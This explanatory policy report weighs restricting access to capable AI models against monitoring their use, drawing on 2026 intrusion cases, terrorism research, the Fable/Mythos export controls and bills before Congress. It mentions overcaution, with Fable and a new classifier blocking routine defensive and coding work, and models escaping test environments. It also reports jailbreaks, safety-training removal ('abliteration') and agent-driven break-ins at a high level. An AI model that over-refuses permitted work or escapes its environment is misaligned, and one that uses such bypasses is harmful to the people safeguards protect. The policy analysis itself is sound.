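# Monitoring AI use or restricting access to AI: how to govern misuse by individuals

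## What the question is: individuals, access to AI and the ways to limit misuse

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, answer questions, write software and, when set up as agents, carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Almost anyone with an internet connection can use one. A few users want help with fraud, hacking, violence or weapons, and people disagree about how to stop them. Governments and AI companies could prevent most people from using the most capable models, leave the models available and act against the people who misuse them, or focus on protecting society from attacks, whatever tools the attackers use. The choice depends on who the attackers are, how much damage one of them can do, and how people get access to models.

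### Small actors and the harm they can do

A small actor is an individual or a small group without the resources of a state or a large organisation. States are few and known, and they have much to lose. Even those that sponsor terrorism tend to keep to limited, deniable operations because they fear escalation, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Small actors, by contrast, are numerous, and most are hard to identify before they act. *Lone-Actor terrorism in Europe* (Craciunas and Muro, 2025) defines lone-actor terrorism as attacks by individuals with no direct affiliation to a terrorist group. These attacks are especially difficult for the police, who have no organisation to infiltrate and few messages between accomplices to intercept.

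The threat of punishment deters some people who might misuse AI more than others. A fraudster wants to stay out of prison and spend the money, but an attacker who expects to die has no such worry. The FBI now has a category, "nihilistic violent extremists", for people who commit crimes mainly out of hatred of society and a wish to see it collapse. CSIS regards them as a bigger biological danger than established terrorist groups, because they have no supporters to protect. An epidemic started by the Islamic State, for example, would also reach its own supporters.

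The harms differ in size and speed, and a measure that is good enough against one can fail against another. Fraud consists of many modest losses. The fraudster has to deceive one victim after another, with forged documents, fake charities or phishing messages (messages that pretend to come from a trusted sender), and each attempt is another chance for somebody to notice. A safeguard that catches nineteen attempts in twenty therefore prevents most of the harm. Network intrusion (breaking into other people's computer systems) moves faster, because AI agents can work on hundreds of targets at once, but victims can often fix the security flaw and restore what they lost.

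A shooting or a stabbing takes minutes and nobody can undo it. Its scale is limited because the attacker usually has to be there in person, and the preparation may last long enough for others to intervene. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) lists 39 extremist attacks and 35 plots in the United States in 2025. A biological weapon is slow and difficult to prepare, and few people have ever tried. But a contagious pathogen keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped. One success could do more harm than all other misuse combined, so a safeguard that catches 19 out of 20 attempts is not nearly good enough.

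### How a person reaches a capable model

A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets during training. If the model is hosted, the file stays on the provider's servers, and every request a user sends, whether from an app or a program, passes through them. The provider can therefore record each request and link it to an account and a payment card. It can also run a classifier, a smaller automated system that checks requests and outputs and flags or blocks those that look harmful. Some users look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards, for instance by presenting the request as fiction. If the provider closes a user's account, the user can try to open another.

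An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the file, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. On 26 May 2026, CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, had by then passed 700 million downloads, according to War on the Rocks' *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026). CSIS judges that the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it, is probably short.

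Running the file takes computing power, or compute, which engineers count in arithmetic operations. A good home computer can handle the smaller models. The largest need several specialised chips, which a user can rent by the hour from a cloud company. The user can also alter the file. In a July 2026 commentary summarised by Small Wars Journal, Adam Hadley, director of the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism, warned of "abliteration", the removal of a model's capacity to refuse. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) tested open models without their safety controls and found that they complied with almost every request.

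| | Hosted model | Open-weight model on rented hardware | Open-weight model on the user's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the provider see? | The account, the payment, every request and every answer | The developer sees nothing after the download. The rental company sees the customer's account and how much compute the customer uses, but normally not the requests | Nothing |
| What can it block? | A single request or answer, while the rest of the service goes on | The developer can block nothing. The rental company can refuse a customer or shut down a machine | Nothing |
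| What can it withdraw? | One user's account, one feature, or the whole model for everybody | The developer can take down the download page, but existing copies keep working. The rental company can end the contract | The developer can take down the download page, but existing copies keep working |

The columns describe arrangements rather than models. Many companies host open-weight models for customers who do not want to run the models themselves, and these companies are in the same position as any other provider of a hosted model.

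### Restriction, monitoring and resilience

Restriction means limiting who can obtain a capable model, or whether its developer releases it at all. Pharmacies restrict strong painkillers by selling them only with a prescription. Restriction requires a chokepoint, which is a scarce input or passage that every would-be user must use and that somebody can control. Uranium is a chokepoint for nuclear weapons, and some proposals treat compute as one for AI. Policymakers must also decide which models to restrict. They can set a fixed-capability target, which is a level of ability that stays the same as the technology advances, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Or they can restrict the most advanced models of the day, whatever their abilities.

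Monitoring means leaving a technology available while observing its use to detect misuse and act on it. For example, nearly every adult can have a payment card, and the bank's software freezes the card when it detects odd purchases.

Resilience is society's capacity to prevent, withstand and recover from an attack, whatever tools the attacker had. Measures that build resilience to AI misuse include well-maintained software, backups, disease surveillance and vaccines.

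In practice, people combine these approaches. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule, taken from banking, requires sellers to verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones. It turns some buyers away and makes the rest easier to trace. When a provider closes an abuser's account, it restricts one person's access based on evidence from monitoring. Restriction can also support resilience by giving defenders time to repair whatever a dangerous new ability threatens. This period, called the adaptation buffer, lasts from when the ability first appears in a restricted model until it becomes widely available.

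### What small actors have gained so far

The value of these measures depends on uplift, or how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. The evidence is strongest for network intrusion. In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found that several hackers had left their copies of Cairn, a platform for running AI agents, exposed on the internet, and he watched them work. According to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), one of them gave the agents instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters and set them on more than 1,200 websites. The agents broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, roughly one target in twelve. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours and cost about $50 in model usage. The hacker appeared to be using both DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude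 Code.

Nobody has established how much data this hacker took, and one victim, the appliance maker SharkNinja, said the site involved held only product support information. The hacker's level of skill is also unknown, but the agents clearly supplied enough labour to do the work of a team. A case from June 2026 bears more directly on skill. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes a beginner who breached 14 companies with the help of two hosted coding agents but left serious gaps in the operation.

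There are many examples of people using AI to plan violent attacks, but few measurements of how much it helped them. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) identifies at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives and how to evade the police, and a 16-year-old in Finland spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates, as ASIS International (2026) reports. It is not known whether either could have carried out the attack without the chatbot.

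Other evidence comes from testing the models themselves. Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist use, and DW (2026) reports that 32 percent of the requests produced usable information. These tests measure what models will provide, and someone with a usable answer would still have more to do to build a working bomb.

The most detailed field evidence concerns a large organisation rather than individuals. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* (2026), they told her that both main factions had specialist AI units, paid for subscriptions on several platforms and trained selected commanders to get round refusals. They credited AI with more powerful explosives and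 better-coordinated attacks by fewer fighters. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and she does not claim that it enabled any attack the group could not have carried out without it. A lone attacker would also lack the foreign trainers the group could call when a model refused.

There is at least one controlled experiment in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on novices working in a physical laboratory, some with access to language models. Those with access were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks, which was modelled on the workflow of reverse genetics (a set of techniques that includes building viruses from their genetic code), but so few people in either group finished that the comparison is weak. The novices with access got further through the protocols, though both groups rated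 YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because video conveys handling skills better than text. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the trial does not show the most a novice could do now. In more recent tests, which GNET (2026) recounts from the *New York Times*, biosecurity experts obtained strikingly detailed suggestions from public chatbots on how to acquire genetic material and assemble and spread pathogens. However, the experts were testing the advice, and nobody had to carry it out.

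### Does AI change what one person can do?

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) made the fullest sceptical argument about AI and terrorism in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, published in *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. They start from the idea of an affordance, which is what a tool lets a particular user do, whether or not its designer intended it. Their example is the Memopark, a cheap pocket timer that reminded motorists when their parking ran out. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA discovered that it made a reliable bomb timer. They argue that terrorists innovate like this, with things that are cheap, at hand and easy to adapt, and seldom at the frontier of knowledge.

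Given that history, Glazzard and colleagues see generative AI as an aid to efficiency. It speeds up propaganda and research on targets, but terrorists could already study a target from a laptop, and more propaganda does not mean more recruits when everyone is competing for the same attention. Chemical and biological weapons still demand a great deal of skill. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in them in the 1990s and early 2000s and never demonstrated a serious operational capability. They add that exaggerated fear does harm too, because it draws money and attention away from ordinary counter-terrorism, and that the fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

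Other evidence is consistent with this. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to CSIS, which expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found the overall threat persistent but not fundamentally changed. Most of those reports date from 2025, though, and any argument from missing evidence should be treated with caution, because Juelich's interviews revealed a practice inside the camps that researchers who study online material had largely missed. Even so, her interviewees mostly described better use of conventional weapons, much as the sceptics would predict.

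A collection of essays from a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University presents the opposite view of the trend. Chan (2026), in *AI risks from non-state actors*, argues that individuals may now be able to do what once took a state or a sophisticated military organisation. An attack on a bank or a utility used to require a team of specialists. A person with a few hundred dollars can now use a model for that expertise, and run hundreds or thousands of agents in parallel to search for weaknesses. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese participant, adds that counter-terrorism has traditionally detected threats by following materials, money and chains of command, and that an individual who replaces an organisation with software leaves fewer of these to follow. Qi Haotian, another participant, is more guarded, arguing that AI becomes most dangerous when combined with other failures,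 such as weak oversight of laboratories.

These accounts are partly about different people. Glazzard and colleagues write about terrorists, and they rank cyber-attacks by hostile states and organised criminals as potentially a far greater risk. The events of autumn 2026 support Chan's view on intrusion, since the whole job takes place on a computer and agents can do all of it. The sceptics' argument may also weaken in time, because they say terrorists prefer cheap, reliable, ready-made tools, and a capable model is becoming one. Their case remains stronger on physical violence. Many attacks fail through stress, inexperience or bad logistics, as CSIS points out, and a chatbot's advice does not remove those obstacles.

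## The case for restricting access to the most capable models

Supporters of restriction worry about the worst case, above all a biological attack, where even one success would be unacceptable. They want someone to establish what the worst user could do with a model before the public gets it. If a developer publishes a model's weights and discovers a month later that the model can guide a novice through making a virus, nobody can recall the weights.

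In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) set out this view at length. They would restrict a technology only if it helps attackers more than defenders and the harm could grow into a catastrophe. They think technologies that favour defenders should spread freely, and they consider it open to debate whether to restrict those that favour attackers but do only local damage.

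Hendrycks and colleagues think that models that can help engineer pathogens or attack infrastructure meet both conditions. A new pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop a treatment, and many familiar viruses still have no cure. Power grids and waterworks often run old software. Their operators cannot easily stop the machinery to update it, and some of the companies that wrote it no longer exist, so known flaws stay open for years or even decades. An attacker needs only one of those flaws, so the defender has to close them all. Hendrycks and colleagues make an exception for software that gets frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser.

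Some supporters of restriction cite Aum Shinrikyo as an example of what terrorists can already do. In 1995 the Japanese cult released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. These supporters argue that a similar group with step-by-step guidance from a model could do far worse. But Aum had thousands of members and its own laboratories, so the example is weaker evidence of what a lone individual could do.

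### The nonproliferation plan

States can deter one another with threats, but terrorists are less predictable, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose limiting what terrorists can obtain. They base their plan on the controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and divide it into three parts: compute security, information security and AI security.

Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them away from terrorists and small hostile states. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat these chips like enriched uranium. They cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute that goes into a model and its performance on standard tests. Inspectors can also count chips, unlike ideas. A seller would apply for a licence identifying the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check the chips against the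 declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. Officials would verify the disposal of any chips an owner wrote off.

Some enforcement could be built into the chips. A chip can estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known landmarks, which is accurate enough to identify the country it is in. Its internal software could shut it down if it left the permitted area or if the supplier stopped renewing its authorisation. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling, not end it.

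Running an existing model takes far fewer chips than training a new one, so the plan also needs information security, which means keeping model weights from thieves and leakers. Companies would give access only to staff who need it and would vet new employees more thoroughly, and governments would share what they know about hackers' methods. The aim is to stop well-funded terrorists from stealing a model, and to stop employees who might leak one on principle. Hendrycks and colleagues do not try to keep out the best foreign intelligence services, because they argue that doing so would take years and drive away the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies.

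They can accept this gap because they think publishing a dangerous model may be far worse than losing it to a rival superpower. A superpower has strong reasons not to start an epidemic, but a published model also reaches people without such reasons. They therefore propose an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

AI security covers the models that companies offer to the public. Developers would train these models to refuse dangerous requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and add "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when its internal processing relates to weapons. With know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a virologist who had proved her identity and her need could get help that the model refuses to a new, anonymous account. Someone who lost access for attempting jailbreaks would have to pass the identity check again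 to regain it. Government testers, some with classified knowledge of weapons, would check whether the safeguards work.

Hendrycks and colleagues would presume a developer partly liable when somebody uses its model to cause significant harm, which would give the developer a reason to keep improving its safeguards. They would not go as far as requiring developers to hold a licence, arguing that good practice changes from year to year and that most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

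Much of AI security is monitoring, and the outright restrictions apply to chips and model weights. The ban on publishing models with the skills of an expert virologist sets a fixed capability threshold. More developers would be able to build such a model as the technology advanced, and the agreement to ban publication would have to bind all of them.

### More access for vetted users

A provider that knows who its users are can offer tiered access, giving the public a limited version of a model and vetted users a fuller one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in this way in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable went on general release with strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.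 Anthropic rates Mythos above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. OpenAI also runs a trusted-access programme.

Providers have reason to separate users because legitimate and malicious requests can look identical. An engineer checking a hospital's network for holes and a criminal planning to break into it may ask a model the same question, and a classifier that reads only the question cannot tell them apart. The provider can do better if it knows who is asking. But restricting access burdens honest people outside the vetted group. Some security professionals complained that Fable blocked much of their routine defensive work, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. A freelance consultant or the only IT worker at a small clinic is also less likely than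 a large company to become a partner.

Companies currently decide for themselves who can use which models. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose giving that decision to independent public bodies such as national AI safety institutes. A tier for learning would consist of deliberately limited models that anyone could download and use anonymously. A tier for exploration would serve researchers and businesses, with checks that become stricter as the models become more capable, from accepting terms of use to verified identity and recorded usage. Frontier models would be open only to vetted organisations with a legitimate need, which would have to identify themselves and have their use recorded. Developers could not publish the weights of these models.

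An evaluator would assign each model to a tier based on its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people will use it, and its intended purpose and safety record. The model would go in the highest tier that any of these factors indicates. A homework tutor that could also help to design a virus would belong in the frontier tier, whatever its developer intended. Autonomy is rated from zero, for a system that only answers prompts, to four, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it runs. A model at level three or four moves towards the frontier tier even if its other abilities are moderate.

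Toh and Jain argue that keeping frontier models hosted lets the provider step in when misuse comes to light, which it cannot do once the weights are public. They do not claim that tiers would eliminate misuse. They cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of compute. Safety tests on the original model reveal little about a copy altered in this way.

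Vetting also has limits, since an approved organisation can have a dishonest employee or lose a password. Another unclear point is what to do with a frontier-tier model once an equally capable one is free to download. Evaluators could keep it in the frontier tier because its abilities are still dangerous, but this would inconvenience honest users while everyone else uses the free equivalent. They could instead move it to a lower tier, which would concede that the restriction was temporary.

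### The export controls of June 2026

The United States government tried a much blunter restriction in the summer of 2026. On 2 June, the White House issued an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation with AI companies over the release of advanced models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

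On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

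Access came back in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, but not for Fable. Anthropic then restored Mythos to a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On the same day another developer, which Mayer Brown leaves unnamed, announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both of Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users around the world the next day.

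The government did not publish its reasons, but Bloomberg obtained the first letter and printed it on 16 June. The letter cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. CyberScoop reported that the Amazon findings had convinced officials that serious jailbreaks were close. The officials were partly relying on Anthropic's own warning about the damage the model's cyber abilities could do in the wrong hands.

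Anthropic then tested whether the Amazon technique had unlocked abilities that other models lacked. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, the directive denied attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, in one case from a company beyond the reach of American export law. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but CyberScoop also found general agreement that the abilities described in the Amazon report were not cutting-edge. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it admits that the classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

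Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the authority to do this. The department fairly often informs a company by private letter that a particular export now needs a licence, usually for sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to named customers in China. This letter applied to every foreign national in the world, a breadth that Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes as unprecedented. The military intelligence rule covers a defined set of countries, and the letter did not specify which military uses the models would serve.

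The lawyers also questioned whether someone who sends a prompt to a model and reads the reply has received an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user never sees the weights or the code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had told companies that remote use of software was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that a bill then pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which implies that it does not already have it.

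The department could reply that access lets a rival copy the model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to an enormous number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that a determined engineer can also reconstruct the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

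Whether or not it was legal, the directive was poorly suited to preventing misuse by small actors. If Anthropic had been able to apply it as written, an American extremist would have kept his access while a Canadian hospital's security team lost theirs. The shutdown also cut off defenders who were using Mythos to find security flaws. The shutdown did show how quickly a government can have a hosted model withdrawn.

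Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, said the affair showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He noted that the same bureau had a permissive policy on selling advanced AI chips to China. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, since they would restrict chips first.

### The bills before Congress

Anthropic responded to the episode by calling for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, but its own proposal disappointed some who wanted such regulation. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that a draft the company had been circulating to lawmakers would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

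*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter *Transformer*, compares three stronger proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | What the government could block | Who would test the models | Status on 5 December 2026 |
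|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A model it finds dangerous, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Revised version from Representative Lori Trahan; not law |
| MONITOR Act | Any advanced model that it has not approved for release | Independent verification organisations | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff on 3 December; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | A model that fails government safety standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy; not law |

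The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill on 23 July, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte. That version combined reporting duties with an emergency power. It applied to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. A summary from Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. The July bill would have overridden some state laws, but Trahan has dropped that provision. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

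The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licensing that Hendrycks and colleagues rejected. Hashim and colleagues think the Act formalizes what the Trump administration already does case by case.

They rank the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with a Republican backer, Maloy. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties and let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Open-weight models may catch up with today's hosted models in less time than that.

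A new Congress convenes in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to introduce them again.

### Whether the controls would have to keep growing

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that restriction can stay within limits. They compare AI with nuclear weapons in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written while the June executive order was still a rumour. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. This was feasible only because enriched uranium is a chokepoint, and they see no physical equivalent for AI. The core techniques are common knowledge, and they estimate that the models available to the public are at most a few months behind the best ones.

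A government that wants to keep an AI capability from the public must keep adding controls. If it restricts the leading American models, people can turn to open-weight ones. If it restricts those too, it has to decide which models developers may release, what researchers may publish, and perhaps whether researchers may take their knowledge abroad. These controls burden people who have misused nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop, and predict that without a stated limit, demands for restriction will grow as the models improve. They also consider the approach brittle, because a single breakthrough that made models cheap to train could defeat it.

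Some see the history of encryption as a warning against restricting AI. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that every product include a back door for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action later reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This history shows that controls can hold back something very useful. It is weaker evidence that controls escalate, because the government eventually gave them up.

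The record of 2026 is also mixed. The government issued a voluntary executive order and, only ten days later, an export control on every foreigner. By December, members of Congress were proposing licences and limits on the growth of capabilities. This looks like the escalation that Kapoor and Narayanan predicted, but the government withdrew the June controls after 18 days, and misuse by individuals is only part of what drives the bills. In its statement on the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs emphasises models that break out of test environments and hack other companies by themselves.

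Hendrycks and colleagues would prohibit publishing open-weight models with the skills of an expert virologist and rely on liability to govern the rest. But this prohibition works only if every country with capable developers observes it. If one developer published such a model anyway, other governments would have to abandon the rule or find harsher ways of enforcing it, such as policing downloads.

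Another reply is that a delay of a few months is worth having even if the controls eventually fail. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that evaluations before release, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare, and that restricting access might help in the short run. This adaptation buffer is most useful in software. An organisation that has Mythos before criminals have anything comparable can find and repair its own flaws, and the repairs last. If developers stage every release this way, defenders get a new head start each time.

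The benefit is uneven, however. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a browser maker can release a fix within days, but a waterworks that has not updated its software for ten years will probably not do so in the next three months. A short delay helps even less against an engineered pathogen, because defenders do not know which one to prepare for and vaccines take time to develop and distribute. For biology, supporters of restriction therefore need controls that last for years, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect such controls to keep growing.

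## The case for leaving AI available and monitoring its use

Nearly everyone who uses a capable model has a legitimate purpose. A restriction strict enough to stop the few offenders would mainly affect people who have done nothing wrong, so supporters of monitoring would rather leave the models available and deal with offenders individually. They also argue that cybersecurity defenders need the same tools as attackers, since defenders have to find a software flaw to repair it and attackers have to find it to exploit it.

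Supporters of monitoring also argue that a provider can detect an offender on its own service and close the account, but learns nothing about someone who has left for a downloaded model. The export controls of June 2026 showed how easily people can leave. Lawfare recounts that the day after Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and promoted it as free of borders. Nobody has shown that offenders moved to it, but anyone who downloaded it could use it without a provider recording their requests.

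### Giving defenders the same tools

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and computer security, makes this case in a short piece, *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, published on 1 July 2026, the day Fable returned. He argues that developers should make frontier cybersecurity abilities widely available in closed models, with "monitoring, abuse detection, and rapid response".

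Saxe thinks defenders stand to gain more from AI than attackers do. Defenders are more numerous, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. A skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses, so AI adds little to such a team's abilities. Defenders are losing now and have a strong reason to adopt anything that helps.

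He also doubts that restricting closed models would deprive attackers of much. By his estimate, open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and an attacker can remove their safety training and train them further for hacking. He expects attackers to avoid relying on closed models because dedicated teams watch for and block them there.

The hacker who used Cairn and the beginner who breached 14 companies both appear to have used hosted coding agents, which counts against part of this argument. Attackers evidently use monitored services, so providers have something to detect, but in these cases they did not detect the misuse in time to prevent the break-ins. Saxe's point about skilled teams also has little bearing on beginners, who have much more to gain from a model's expertise.

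His argument depends on defenders using what they are given. He wants them to concentrate on fixing neglected basic problems, such as outdated software with known flaws, login pages exposed to the internet, and accounts that need only a password. Slow-moving operators such as waterworks would be the hardest to reach.

Besides monitored access, Saxe wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would let attackers use more capable models without being monitored. But he thinks it is more dangerous for democracies to depend on Chinese models, which might run commands on servers throughout their economies. His argument is about cybersecurity, and he does not extend it to biological weapons.

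### Treating misuse like fraud

The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, makes a similar case on economic grounds. Its summary of *You Can't Export-Control the Future* compares AI to malware rather than uranium, because AI is hard to contain and easy to adapt. The centre expects good governance to look more like fraud prevention than nonproliferation. Such governance would focus on the points where people gain access to models, including cloud services, identity checks and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send requests to a model.

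Kristian Stout, writing for the centre in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), calls the companies that provide this access the likely "least-cost avoiders", a term from the economics of law for the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. A provider sees new accounts, payments, attempts to disguise a location and patterns of requests long before a regulator could. Stout adds that a provider would have less incentive to use this information if governments restricted its open-weight competitors while tolerating its own poor security.

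His main example is the copying of models through distillation. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This shows that a provider can uncover a large operation, though in this case only after the laboratories had the answers. It is weaker evidence about small actors, because copying a model takes millions of requests, while someone planning an attack may need only a few dozen, which leave much less of a pattern.

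Stout also thinks rules about services are more likely to survive in court than bans on model files. American export regulations generally do not cover freely published software. Banning a model file under the government's emergency economic powers would conflict with an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

He wants open-weight models to remain available partly because they are cheap enough to defend ordinary devices. A $200-a-month subscription is too expensive to protect billions of phones and computers, but a small local model could check messages for phishing or review a computer's logs. However, the provider-level monitoring he favours does not cover an attacker who runs such a model privately.

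### What monitoring can mean

Monitoring proposals differ in whom or what to watch, and some still work when the attacker has a private copy of a model.

| What is under observation | Who observes it | A possible warning sign | Does it help if the attacker runs a model privately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of hosted models | The provider | Repeated requests for help breaking into a named company | No |
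| Buyers of compute | Chip sellers and cloud companies | An unknown customer renting thousands of chips | Only if the attacker needs a lot of hardware |
| Buyers of dangerous materials | Suppliers of DNA, chemicals and laboratory equipment | An order for part of a dangerous virus | Yes, if the attack needs those materials |
| Persons | Police and intelligence services | Threats, or visible preparations for an attack | Yes, if they notice the person in time |
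| The state of the technology | Governments and independent testers | A new model passing a test that earlier models failed | It shows what the model makes possible but identifies no attacker |

Know-your-customer rules for compute belong in the second row. In November 2026 the Trump administration issued rules limiting remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). As the title indicates, the rules target China rather than lone attackers. Monitoring materials is more relevant to a lone attacker who wants to make a pathogen, because a model's instructions are useless without materials, but it does nothing against a hacker, who needs none.

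### Monitoring the technology: American policy since 2024

President Biden's executive order on AI directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department, to review the risks and benefits of powerful open-weight models. The agency considered three options: restricting the publication of weights, continuously evaluating the models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. In July 2024 it recommended continuous evaluation. It advised against restricting the open-weight models then available, but left open the possibility of restricting later ones (NTIA, 2024).

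Under this plan, officials would choose indicators for particular risks and set a threshold for each. If an indicator crossed its threshold, they would consider restricting access to models or taking another measure, such as controlling the materials for a biological weapon. NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, and much of its advice was about building that capacity.

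The plan also depends on officials spotting a dangerous ability while only closed models have it, because nobody can recall published weights. Officials then need to use the adaptation buffer, the time before open models gain the same ability, to prepare.

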